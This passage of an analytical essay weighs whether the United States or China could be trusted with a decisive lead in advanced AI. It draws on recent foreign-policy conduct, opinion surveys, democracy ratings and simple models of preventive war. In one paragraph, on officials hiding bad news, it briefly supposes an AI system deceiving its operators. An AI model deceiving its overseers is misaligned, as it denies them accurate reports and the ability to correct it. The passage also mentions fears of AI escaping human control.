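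That argument does not cover Trump's treatment of Brazil, though it might justify pressing Germany to buy more tanks. In July 2025 he imposed a 40 per cent tariff to make Brazil's government drop the case against Jair Bolsonaro, a former president and Trump ally on trial for plotting a coup. Brazil refused, and Trump later lifted part of the tariff. He also announced an extra 10 per cent tariff on Canada because Ontario's government had run a television advertisement against his tariffs. Neither dispute had much to do with trade. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of his tariffs did not authorise them, and the administration turned to trade laws instead.

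#### Agreements and institutions

In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, which his administration considered wasteful or contrary to American interests. In *Is the United States Drifting Toward Rogue State Perception?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the attorney Michael Greif counts this among the signs of a country that treats rules as optional. The best answer is that most treaties let members leave, and that a government that leaves openly is more honest than one that stays and cheats. This is a good defence of quitting the Paris climate agreement.

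It is a poor defence of US conduct at the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping. The organisation was due to vote in October 2025 on a plan to make ships pay for their emissions. Trump called the plan a "scam", and his administration threatened governments that supported it with tariffs and sanctions until members postponed the vote for a year. Washington was stopping other countries from making a rule that it could have stayed out of. Trump has also put sanctions on senior officials of the International Criminal Court and, Walt says, broken agreements he had negotiated himself.

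One of Walt's examples concerns AI chips. Influential people in the UAE and elsewhere bought billions of dollars' worth of tokens from World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, around the time the UAE got special access to advanced chips. The timing does not prove there was a deal, and the White House has denied any conflict of interest. But these purchases from a president's family business give outsiders another reason to doubt that the United States decides who gets chips based on how responsible the buyer is.

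### China and Russia by the same test

Russia did worse on nearly every count. It continued the invasion of Ukraine it began in 2022, and claims five Ukrainian regions as its own. UN monitors had verified about 15,000 civilian deaths by the end of 2025, and they believe the true number is higher. Beckley also cites torture and the abduction of children. The International Criminal Court has issued an arrest warrant for President Putin over the abductions. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones flew into Poland, though Moscow denied targeting it. Russia says it is defending Russian speakers and stopping NATO from advancing towards its border. Some Western scholars agree that NATO's expansion provoked the war. That expansion may explain why Russia felt threatened, but it does not give Russia a right to annex its neighbour's land.

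China did not go to war in these two years, but it used its coastguard and navy to drive Philippine vessels from disputed waters. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer crashed into a Chinese coastguard ship while both were chasing a Philippine patrol boat. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims to those waters, but Beijing does not accept the ruling. China also held large military exercises around Taiwan in April and December 2025. It considers Taiwan one of its provinces and the dispute an internal matter.

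China's economic pressure looks much like Washington's. Citing national security, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors and weapons. Most observers saw this as a reply to American tariffs, but the restrictions also hurt European and Japanese companies. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. China responded by advising its citizens not to visit Japan and stopping imports of Japanese seafood. This closely resembles Washington's punishment of Canada over an advertisement.

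| Conduct, 2025–26 | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on other states | Iran, Venezuela | None | Ukraine |
| Territory | Threatened to take Greenland, then eased off | Military pressure on Taiwan and the Philippines | Occupies and claims parts of Ukraine |
| Economic pressure over politics | Brazil, Canada | Japan | Moldova, by cutting off gas |
| Rulings and agreements | Left 66 organisations, put sanctions on court officials | Rejects the 2016 ruling on the South China Sea | Ignores a 2022 World Court order to stop its invasion |

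American conduct has moved closer to that of the states Washington condemns, above all in its threats to allies' territory and its use of tariffs to retaliate over political disputes. The United States also had a worse record than China of attacking other states over these two years. But Washington had used force without the Security Council's approval before, as in Iraq in 2003, so its treatment of allies has changed more than its willingness to fight.

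None of this makes the United States equivalent to Russia. Its president threatened Greenland but backed down, whereas Russia invaded Ukraine, and Washington has not annexed any part of Iran or Venezuela. The critics don't claim equivalence either. Kagan calls the invasion of Ukraine Europe's most brazen territorial aggression since the Second World War, and Beckley warns that a larger Russian or Chinese sphere would spread "the machinery of state terror". The United States now seems more likely to abuse a decisive lead than it did before, but there is no reason to think Russia has become less likely to do so.

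China is harder to judge. It has avoided war, which counts in its favour, but American forces and well-armed neighbours have given it good reasons to be careful. Brookings' *Will China replace America on the world stage?* notes that China did not try to take over America's role in the Gulf during the Iran war because it saw no urgent need, and that this could change. Beckley is sure that China would expand if nobody stopped it, since great powers have rarely stopped on their own. He bases this forecast on other countries' histories, including America's in the nineteenth century, so it applies to other great powers as well as China.

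### China's claim to be the responsible party in AI

Beijing presents itself as the more responsible power in AI governance, and it does support shared rules more than Washington does. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise the technology. China supports a UN role in governing AI, which the Trump administration resists. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to use. China has regulated AI at home too. Since September 2025, for example, it has required online services to label AI-generated content.

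China's conduct is less reassuring. It declined to endorse the military AI documents of 2024 and 2026, and the United States also declined to endorse the second. It requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so part of what it calls AI safety is censorship. Chinese police have used facial recognition and other AI systems to monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an attack on about thirty organisations. Beijing rejected the accusation, which rests mainly on the company's own investigation.

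The proposed organisation would also require little sacrifice from China, because a body for cooperation need not limit what its members build. A country behind in a race has more to gain from sharing than the leader does, so China's support for shared rules today is little evidence of what it would do if it were ahead. Opening its own military AI projects to foreign inspectors would be more convincing. Walt calls China's declarations about serving all mankind "obviously self-serving", but he adds that some countries find them attractive compared with American threats. Chinese diplomats have added to this appeal by dropping the insults they routinely directed at other governments a few years ago.

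### Whether the distinction was ever principled

Washington's list of rogue states in the 1980s and 1990s followed hostility to the United States more closely than conduct. Walt's history of the period after the Cold War fits this pattern. He writes that leaders of both American parties expected serious opposition only from a few minor rogue states, and were willing to coerce or overthrow hostile governments while sparing their partners. In *The United States Is Still Addicted to War* (Walt, 2026), he set out to explain why every American president ends up in a major military campaign.

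Kagan offers evidence that rogue and responsible states did behave differently, even though the label was biased. He quotes the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who wrote that "unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others". By that logic, other countries should have united against the United States after 1945 or after 1991. Instead, many of the richest and best armed chose to ally with it, and they stayed through the wars in Vietnam and Iraq. Governments with their own survival at stake had studied American conduct closely and judged it tolerable.

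Kagan overstates the case when he says that other powers never considered balancing against the United States, since the Soviet Union did so for forty years. His evidence also comes mainly from countries that Washington protected. Chileans and Iranians, whose governments it helped overthrow, had a different experience. The record supports the narrower conclusion that the United States followed rules more reliably with its allies than with anyone else.

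Walt writes that American leaders treated allies generously during the Cold War because they thought the allies' prosperity was essential to containing the Soviet Union. If so, much of their restraint came from needing allies. This matters for AI because Beckley expects technology to reduce that need.

If American conduct was never better than that of its rivals, it cannot have sunk to their level since 2025. A critic who wants to make both claims has to weaken them, and say that the United States always broke the rules with its enemies and has recently begun to break them with its friends too.

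### How opinion abroad has changed

Surveys provide the clearest evidence of change. In the spring of 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed 42,151 adults in 36 countries. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) compares the results with earlier ones for the 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023.

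| Median across the same 20 countries | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of the United States | 58% | 54% | 48% | 36% |
| Favourable view of China | 32% | 33% | 38% | 46% |
| Confidence in the US president | 54% | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Confidence in Xi Jinping | 19% | 19% | 25% | 31% |

People viewed China more favourably than the United States in 25 of the 36 countries and less favourably in six, among them Israel, Japan and India. China had not been ahead before in about 20 years of Pew polling, according to Michigan Public (2026). The United States' standing has fallen most steeply among some of its closest partners. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Canadians who called the United States a reliable partner fell from 83 per cent in 2022 to 35 per cent in 2026. In 17 middle-income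 countries, a median of 75 per cent thought the United States interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 45 per cent for China.

Pew Research Center has also asked people whether they trust the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) gives the results for 25 countries, where Pew interviewed 28,333 people outside the United States and a sample of Americans. *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports answers to the same question from 13,696 adults in 12 other countries.

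| Median who trust each to regulate AI | 25 countries, 2025 | 12 other countries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 43% |

The two surveys have no country in common, so the table cannot show whether trust in Europe fell or trust in China rose. The 2025 group included ten European countries. Most of the 2026 group are middle-income countries such as Pakistan, Peru and Ghana, where people tend to like China more than people in rich countries do. The second survey does show that distrust of China on AI is far from universal. China came first in five of the 12 places, while the United States beat both of its rivals only in the Philippines.

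Answers about AI also depend heavily on what people think of a country in general. In Peru, 57 per cent of those who liked China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26 per cent of those who did not. Moira Fagan, a Pew researcher quoted in IOL's *IA vai roubar empregos?*, thinks China's improving image probably explains much of its high score. The question about regulating AI is also narrower than the one about a decisive lead, because a person might trust Beijing to write sensible rules for chatbots and still not want it to have military supremacy.

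Public opinion responds to conduct. Wike and colleagues found signs that views of the United States worsened in some countries during the interview period, as the Iran war went on. However, people judge the same conduct very differently. In Nigeria, 87 per cent of Christians had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, but only 33 per cent of Muslims did. News Times' *New survey finds decline in trust of US among key allies* (2026) reports median confidence of 31 per cent in Putin and 23 per cent in Trump across the 36 countries. Russia was then in the fifth year of its invasion of Ukraine, so these ratings cannot simply reflect who behaves worse.

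People still see a difference between the United States and China on personal freedom, although a smaller one. In 2021, 61 per cent of Swedes thought that the American government respected its people's freedoms, and 3 per cent thought the Chinese government did. By 2026 the figures were 27 and 6 per cent. The gap had shrunk from 58 points to 21, almost entirely because the American figure fell, but Swedes were still more than four times as likely to say that the American government respected its people's freedoms as to say it of the Chinese government.

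In half of the 12 countries Pew surveyed about AI in 2026, people trusted their own government to regulate it more than they trusted the United States, China or the European Union. In Pakistan and Bangladesh, about eight in ten people trusted their own government to regulate AI, though neither country is close to building frontier AI.

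## How to judge whether a government can be trusted with advanced AI

Surveys show which governments people trust, but people can misjudge a foreign government, and they may trust it in one respect and not in another. Four things mostly decide whether a government would be a safe holder of transformative AI:

- Aims: what the people running the government would want to do with the system.
- Constraints on the executive: whether institutions at home could stop the head of government from misusing it.
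- Competence: whether the government could prevent accidents, theft and loss of control over the system.
- Openness to verification: whether the government would let outsiders check how it used the system.

### Evidence on each criterion

Any government can easily announce good aims. How it treats people who cannot resist it, such as prisoners and minorities, is a better guide, because a decisive lead in AI would leave everyone unable to resist it. Evidence about aims also goes out of date quickly, since a new leader may have different ones.

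Constraints leave a clearer record. An observer can check whether courts have ruled against the government on something it cared about, whether it obeyed, and whether leaders who lost elections left office. A constraint that nobody has used for decades may no longer work, so frequent and messy clashes between a president and judges can be a better sign than courts that never object.

The evidence of a government's competence is its record of accidents and near misses, and how it treats staff who report them. Governments hide near misses when they can, so an open country will tend to look more accident-prone than a secretive one with the same number of accidents.

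The best evidence that a government would accept verification is that it has already let a rival inspect something important. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year, until the pandemic stopped the visits in 2020. China admits international inspectors to its chemical plants, but it has never joined a treaty that lets a rival inspect its nuclear forces. Neither the United States nor China has opened its military AI projects to the other.

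A single score for all four criteria would imply that strength in one makes up for weakness in another, which is often false. Competence helps prevent accidents under any government, but it also makes a government with bad aims more dangerous, and adding the four together would rank a skilled tyranny above a clumsy one. Some of the criteria also conflict. Inspectors may learn secrets that help a thief copy the system, and a government that must consult courts and legislators will be slower in an emergency. The Commerce Department could cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in an evening partly because Congress had exempted export decisions from the usual checks.

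How much weight to give each criterion depends on which disaster seems most likely. Someone who mainly fears that AI will escape human control should care most about competence and verification, while someone more worried about a permanent dictatorship should care more about aims and constraints.

### The V-Dem and Freedom House ratings

Two organisations publish well-known ratings of how countries govern themselves. Neither assesses fitness to hold AI, and their ratings bear mainly on constraints.

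Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks country experts detailed questions, such as how far the government censors the media. According to V-Dem, five or more experts typically answer each question, so that no one person decides a score. A statistical model combines their answers and allows for some experts being stricter than others. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025 on scales from 0 to 1.

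| Country | Liberal democracy | World rank | Electoral democracy | Checks, rights and rule of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 | 9 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| United Kingdom | 0.69 | 30 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| United States | 0.57 | 51 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Singapore | 0.36 | 87 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 | 155 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| China | 0.04 | 171 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

V-Dem calculates the liberal democracy score from the last two columns. If *L* is the score for checks, rights and rule of law, and *E* is the electoral score raised to the power 1.585, the formula in its codebook is:

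0.25*E* + 0.25*L* + 0.5*EL*

For the United States, *E* is 0.74 to the power 1.585, or about 0.62, and *L* is 0.75. The formula gives 0.155 + 0.188 + 0.233, or about 0.58, which matches the published 0.57 apart from rounding. The product of the two parts carries half the weight, so a country cannot score well by doing well on only one.

The combined score can hide important differences, such as those between Singapore and the United States. The two are level on checks, rights and rule of law, within the margin of error, but Singapore's elections are much less competitive. Someone who wants judges to be able to stop a minister from misusing AI might trust the two governments about equally, but someone who wants voters to be able to replace the minister would trust Singapore's less.

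Freedom House, a pro-democracy organisation in Washington, uses a simpler method. Its analysts answer 25 questions about each country and award 0 to 4 points for each, for a maximum of 100. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the United States 81 points and still rates it "Free". The country got full marks for electing its president fairly and for giving the opposition a realistic chance of winning power. It got only two points out of four on whether elected representatives determine policy, because Congress had often failed to do its work while the president claimed more authority. bne IntelliNews' *Democracy fading as autocractic rulers gain ground* reports that China scored 9 and Russia 12, both unchanged from the year before.

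The American score is the lowest since Freedom House began its 100-point scale in 2002, and equal to South Africa's (L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026)). The decline began before 2025. Democracy Without Borders notes that the United States has lost 12 points over 20 years, compared with an average of 4 in the European Union.

Freedom House and V-Dem both lowered their scores for the United States in 2025, but by different amounts. Freedom House's score fell from 84 to 81, or less than 4 per cent, while V-Dem's fell from 0.75 to 0.57, or 24 per cent. This is probably partly because Freedom House awards whole points on each question, so a government can get noticeably worse without losing one. V-Dem's score is also not precise to two decimal places. Its low and high estimates for the United States are 0.51 and 0.62, a range that includes the best estimates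 for 21 other countries, from Vanuatu in 42nd place to Peru in 63rd.

V-Dem's component scores are more useful than its overall index for judging whether a government can be trusted with AI. Legislative constraints on the American president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, the lowest level in over a century, while judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. On a scale from 0 to 4, the experts' rating of whether Congress would investigate wrongdoing by the executive fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. This evidence suggests that judges would be more likely than Congress to constrain an American president who misused a powerful AI system. Relying on judges is a weakness because they can act only when somebody brings a case, and few people outside government would know enough about a secret programme to bring one.

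### Whether the experts are biased

In 2024 two American political scientists, Andrew Little and Anne Meng, questioned how much expert ratings of democracy can show. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* looked at facts that need little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists are in prison. These showed little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade, although the experts' scores had fallen. Little and Meng thought the simplest explanation was that experts had become gloomier, perhaps because of heavy news coverage of threats to democracy. They could not rule out that leaders had switched to subtler methods that only an expert would notice.

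V-Dem researchers replied that election results and term limits cover only part of democracy. A government can bully broadcasters and ignore auditors for years without losing or cancelling an election. The researchers also reported little evidence in their own data that experts' standards had changed.

The reply is fairly convincing on the American case. If experts everywhere had become gloomier in 2025, scores should have fallen in many countries, but V-Dem found no statistically significant change in 175 of 179. Four of the project's five principal investigators said in a commentary published alongside the main report that some of the report's conclusions about global decline were overstated, but they still described the American fall as "the big story".

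Bias that affects only the US ratings is harder to rule out, because a separate group of experts rates each country, and American academics lean heavily to the left. Nord and colleagues describe the theory that the president should control the whole executive branch as "a fringe constitutional doctrine", but the US Supreme Court has accepted parts of it since 2020. Supporters of the theory argue that an elected president who dismisses officials makes government more answerable to voters. Experts who reject that argument will see the same dismissals as a loss of constraint on the president.

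Facts that anyone can count can partly check the experts' judgments. In 2025 President Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. He dismissed the inspectors general, who audit the government internally, at at least 17 agencies. Opponents filed more than 600 lawsuits against his administration. These figures support the experts on the direction of change, particularly in Congress, but cannot show whether the right score is 0.57 or 0.67.

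Freedom House faces the opposite suspicion because it has received much of its money from the US government. The political scientist Nils Steiner found that it rated American allies too generously before 1988, though the evidence of this since then is weaker. That bias would not easily explain its low score for the United States. The gap between the United States and China, which matters most for comparing the main candidates, is very wide on both organisations' scales.

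### The midterm elections of 2026

Both 2026 editions describe the world at the end of 2025, so neither covers the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. V-Dem reassesses the quality of elections only in years when a country holds them, so its 2025 score for the United States still reflects the 2024 election, which went smoothly and whose result the loser accepted. The midterms give V-Dem new evidence for that part of the score. They also decide who controls Congress, the branch whose constraints on the executive had weakened most.

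Disputes over the rules began more than a year earlier. At Trump's request, Republicans in Texas, Missouri and North Carolina redrew their districts to gain about seven seats in the House of Representatives. Democrats in California responded with a map meant to gain them five. At the end of 2025 the Republicans held the House by 218 seats to 213, so maps alone could plausibly decide the majority. Both parties have long drawn districts to their own advantage, but usually once a decade, after the census.

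Trump also tried to change how states run elections. In March 2025 he ordered them to require proof of citizenship from voters and to accept federal oversight of vote counting. A federal court permanently blocked the order in October, ruling that it exceeded his powers, and the administration appealed. The Justice Department asked almost every state for its voter lists and sued the 24 that refused. In January 2026 the FBI searched the election warehouse of Fulton County, Georgia, where Trump had claimed fraud in 2020. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, had only two of its six members and could not carry out many of its duties.

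The administration says it wants to prevent fraud, though Freedom House describes voter fraud as very rare. These measures worried observers, but the courts stopped the most far-reaching one, and the states kept control of vote counting.

To judge the elections themselves, an observer would need to know whether officials certified results on time, whether losing candidates conceded, and whether the House seated everyone who won. A Speaker can delay that last step, as Mike Johnson did in autumn 2025 when he kept Adelita Grijalva, a newly elected Democrat, waiting more than six weeks for her seat. If Trump's party accepted losses that cost it the House, that would be strong evidence that elections still constrain the executive. An orderly election that it won would be weaker evidence, because a president's party loses nothing by accepting results that it likes.

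### How often rich, old democracies break down

The historical record is more reassuring than the recent scores. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization* (1997) that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. In a more recent analysis of this kind, *How Great Is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), Daniel Treisman found that recent breakdowns mostly occurred in poorer countries with little experience of democracy, as past patterns would suggest. He estimated that the annual risk of a breakdown was extremely low for a country as rich as the United States and with as long a democratic history.

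A country can be at risk of a breakdown even if similar countries have never had one. Suppose, as a round figure, that 25 rich and long-established democracies had each lasted 50 years without a breakdown, for a total of 1,250 country-years. A statistical rule of thumb for events that have never happened is that, with 95 per cent confidence, the yearly risk is no higher than 3 divided by the number of years observed. That gives a limit of 3 ÷ 1,250, or 0.24 per cent. The true limit is somewhat higher because these countries traded with and defended one another, so their histories are not independent.

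There are two reasons to expect a higher figure for the United States. First, constraints can fail without democracy breaking down. A president could ignore Congress between fair elections, and that would be dangerous enough in a country with transformative AI. Second, the United States no longer looks like a typical member of the group. According to V-Dem, only 36 of the 25,464 yearly observations in its data since 1789 show a larger one-year fall in liberal democracy than the US one. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded.

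Hungary also shows that wealth does not fully protect a democracy. It was much richer than Argentina had been in 1975, but by the end of the 2010s V-Dem no longer classed it as a democracy. However, Hungarian democracy was then less than 30 years old, while American institutions have survived a civil war and the resignation of a president.

### How long constraints might last

A small yearly risk that constraints fail adds up over a long lead. If that risk is *h*, the chance that the constraints last *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. The yearly risks below are illustrative, not estimates for any country.

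| Yearly risk of failure | Constraints last 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | 98% | 95% | 89% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 3% | 74% | 54% | 22% |

If constraints had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, they would probably outlast the present generation of leaders. At 3 per cent, their chance of lasting 20 years is only slightly better than even. The historical record supports the first row of the table, while someone alarmed by the events of 2025 might choose the third. An observer can hardly tell 1 per cent from 3 per cent in any given year, but the difference over 20 years is very large.

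The formula treats every failure as permanent, which is too pessimistic for ordinary politics. Nord and colleagues report that countries have reversed about 70 per cent of the episodes in the current worldwide wave of democratic decline, often around the first election after the decline began. If the same share of failures were reversible, a 3 per cent yearly risk of failure would mean a 0.9 per cent yearly risk of permanent failure, and an 83 per cent chance of avoiding one for 20 years. But those recoveries depended on opposition parties, protesters and judges whom the government could not overpower. A government with a decisive lead might prevent a recovery, so the 70 per cent figure may not apply to the case that matters most.

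The same arithmetic gives a rough value for the gap between American and Chinese control. Suppose that over 20 years each country has a 50 per cent chance of having a leader who would abuse a decisive lead. Suppose also that American constraints would stop such a leader for as long as they last, and that nothing would stop a Chinese one. The chance of abuse under China is then 50 per cent. Under the United States it is 50 per cent multiplied by the chance that constraints have failed:

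- At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, 50% × 18% = 9%, which is 41 points lower than China's figure.
- At 3 per cent, 50% × 46% = 23%, which is 27 points lower.

So even fairly fragile constraints reduce the risk considerably if the two countries' leaders are otherwise alike. The calculation understates the risk from the United States in one way, because it treats bad leaders and failed constraints as independent. In practice, leaders who want to abuse power are the most likely to dismantle the constraints.

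### The case for American control

The strongest argument for the United States is that it can find and correct its mistakes without replacing its system of government. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had suffered a major famine, because newspapers report hunger and governments that ignore it lose elections. By contrast, in China between 1958 and 1961, local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors. The state kept taking grain from starving villages, and tens of millions of people died.

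Sen also acknowledged that the argument has limits. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate exceeded China's by enough to kill more people every eight years than China's famine had. Newspapers and voters reacted to sudden disasters but tolerated slow ones. Democracies might react quickly to a dramatic AI accident but tolerate a gradual loss of privacy or of human control.

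Secrecy makes a government's abuses even harder to correct. The US National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk in 2001. The public learned the scale of the programme only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, fled the country and leaked documents to journalists. In 2015 an appeals court found the programme unlawful and Congress ended it. The press, a court and the legislature all did their jobs, but correction depended on a leak and took fourteen years, and a lead in AI could become decisive in far less time.

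Constraints on the American government were still working in 2025 and 2026, though under strain. Four federal judges ruled against Trump's orders punishing law firms that had represented his opponents, and the administration appealed. Freedom House found that courts upheld many challenges to his policies. But the Supreme Court often let the policies continue until a final ruling. A temporary victory like that could be enough for a president who needed an AI system for only a few months.

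One contributor to the forum discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* expects that if AI took most people's jobs, American voters would force even a staunchly capitalist country to share the wealth. He compares this to China's turn towards markets after Mao. The comparison partly undermines his point, because China made that turn without elections. But the change came only after Mao died, by which time his policies had caused a famine and a decade of political violence.

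The United States also has an advantage in AI safety research, which bears on competence. The same contributor asks where to find Chinese equivalents of METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and of the detailed safety plans that American companies publish. He also points to employees who resigned over safety or protested against military contracts. Another participant replies that leading laboratories everywhere publish little. China's safety community is smaller, but it includes Andrew Yao, the country's best-known computer scientist, who co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warning that humanity could lose control of AI.

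But a country with a strong research community can still have an incompetent government. By one estimate, more than 300,000 employees left the US federal government in 2025, and critics quoted by Nord and colleagues say that some of Trump's appointees had no relevant qualifications. A government that ignores or loses its specialists gains little from having good ones in the country.

### The case for Chinese control, or for no clear ranking

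Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the Communist Party tolerates no rival centre of power, so it would watch closely for any AI system that might become one. On this view, the party's intolerance of rivals, usually the main reason to distrust it, would make it more careful than a democracy that leaves AI to competing companies.

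The Chinese Communist Party has shown that it can stop powerful companies quickly. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market launch of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before it was due to become the largest in history. Since 2023, China has required security assessments of chatbots that could influence public opinion. The government has also publicised rulings that protect workers whose employers wanted to replace them with AI, which makes adopting AI less profitable. This suggests that the government is willing to slow AI down for its own reasons. In the United States, companies mostly set the pace.

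Shih's argument is strongest if the main danger is that AI escapes human control, because the party shares everyone else's interest in preventing that. It is much weaker evidence of what the party would do with an AI that obeyed it. An AI that never threatened the party would also be an excellent tool for finding and silencing the party's opponents. The argument is therefore about the party's competence and gives little reason to trust its aims.

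Officials who fear punishment hide bad news, which is a serious objection even on competence. After local authorities covered up the spread of SARS in 2003, China built a computer system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local officials discouraged doctors from using the system. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues, and he died of the disease in February 2020. The central government had paid for early warning but did not get it in time. An engineer who noticed an AI system deceiving its operators might hide the problem for the same reason as the officials in Wuhan.

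A defender could answer that the party worries more about AI than it did about an unknown pneumonia, and that it could put its own inspectors in every laboratory. Inspectors might help, but one who reports a dangerous system also admits that a laboratory under his supervision built it. American companies also have reasons to hide bad news, since they can lose customers and investors over it. But their employees can take it to a journalist, a court or a member of Congress, usually without risking prison unless the information is secret.

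People who are citizens of neither the United States nor China have a different reason to doubt a clear ranking. The person who began the forum discussion, who is one of them, asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under either system. V-Dem and Freedom House ratings do not cover this, because they measure how a government treats the people it rules. A Ghanaian has no vote in either country. The US Supreme Court held in 1990 that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches does not protect foreigners' property abroad, and American law allows intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' messages overseas without individual warrants. The United States also attacked two countries in 2026, while China attacked none.

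If American constraints stop only a quarter of the abuses that harm foreigners, the advantage of American control in the earlier arithmetic falls from 41 points to about 10 at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, and from 27 to about 7 at 3 per cent. The figure of a quarter is invented, but a foreigner can reasonably use a much lower figure than an American would. With a gap that small, a modest difference in aims or competence could reverse the ranking.

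The usual test is how each government has treated people wholly in its power. In Xinjiang, China detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims without trial, and in 2022 the UN human rights office said that its conduct there might amount to crimes against humanity. China promised Britain in 1984 that Hong Kong would keep its freedoms until 2047, but in 2020 it imposed a security law that the authorities have used to jail much of the opposition. The United States has held about 780 foreign men at Guantánamo Bay since 2002, most without charge. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that they could challenge their detention in American courts, and confirmed this in 2008 after Congress had tried to take the right away. The government eventually released most of the men.

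One participant in the discussion says that the police state in Xinjiang goes beyond anything the United States has done to its own citizens. That is a fair comparison for recent decades, though slavery makes it hard to defend over the whole of American history. Guantánamo was far smaller, and the US Supreme Court first intervened about two years after the camp opened, while no Chinese court has intervened in Xinjiang.

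This evidence counts against China's aims even for someone who lives in neither country, because a government that treats its own minorities this way gives foreigners little reason to expect better. It does not show that American aims towards foreigners are good, so a foreigner who ranks the United States first may do so mainly because of its courts and press, which only partly protect people abroad. Outside inspectors would not have that limit, and if either government let them check its most advanced AI projects, a Ghanaian would depend less on American judges or on the party's fear of rivals.

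## How a democracy with a decisive lead would act abroad

A state that leads in AI but expects a rival to catch up has an incentive to use its lead while it can, even if neither side wants a war. Democracies have this incentive as much as dictatorships do. Nobody knows how a democracy would respond to it, but the United States has been in a roughly comparable position twice. From 1945 to 1949 no other country had the atomic bomb, and after 1991 no other country came close to American military power.

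### Why a leader might attack a rival that wants peace

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explained why they can fail to do so even if each understands the other's aims perfectly. One obstacle is the commitment problem. There is no world government to hold a rising state to today's terms once it is strong enough to demand better ones. The declining state may therefore start a preventive war even if it expects no attack, because it fears the terms it would have to accept later.

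Suppose that a leader and a rival are dividing something worth 1 unit in each of two periods, such as influence over a region. If the leader attacks at once, it wins both units with probability *p* and loses *c* in the fighting, so attacking is worth 2*p* − *c*. If it waits, the rival can give it at most the whole first unit. By the second period, the leader's chance of winning a war has changed to *q*. The rival could then expect 1 − *q* − *r* from fighting, where *r* is its own losses from war, so it will not accept less. The leader can therefore get at most *q* + *r* in the second period and 1 + *q* + *r* in total.

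If the leader's chance of winning a war now (*p*) is 0.95 and each side loses 0.2 by fighting, attacking is worth 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7 to the leader. If its chance of winning later (*q*) would fall to 0.3, waiting is worth at most 1.5, so the leader does better by attacking. If *q* would be 0.6, waiting could be worth 1.8, and peace is possible. Waiting can be worth as much as attacking only if *q* is at least 0.5.

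Waiting is worth at most 1.8, because that figure assumes the leader can still dictate terms in the second period. In Fearon's version, the stronger rival dictates them and leaves the leader just enough to keep it from fighting. With a war cost of 0.2, the leader gets 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in that period. Waiting is then worth 1.4, so the leader does better by attacking after all.

The risk of nuclear retaliation changes the answer by raising *c*. Suppose an attack carries a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear reply, and the leader would lose 10 units in that reply, five times the total at stake. This adds 0.5 to the expected loss from attacking.

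| Leader's later chance of winning | Attack, no retaliation (*c* = 0.2) | Attack, 5% chance of retaliation (*c* = 0.7) | Most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

At the higher cost, attacking is no better than the best peaceful outcome, even if the leader would certainly lose a later war.

A longer future makes attacking more tempting, because the winner keeps its gains for longer but suffers the war's losses only once. With ten periods instead of two, no retaliation and a later chance of 0.6, attacking is worth 9.5 − 0.2 = 9.3, while waiting is worth at most 1 + (9 × 0.6) + 0.2 = 6.6. A leader that expected AI to settle the world order for good would be in this position.

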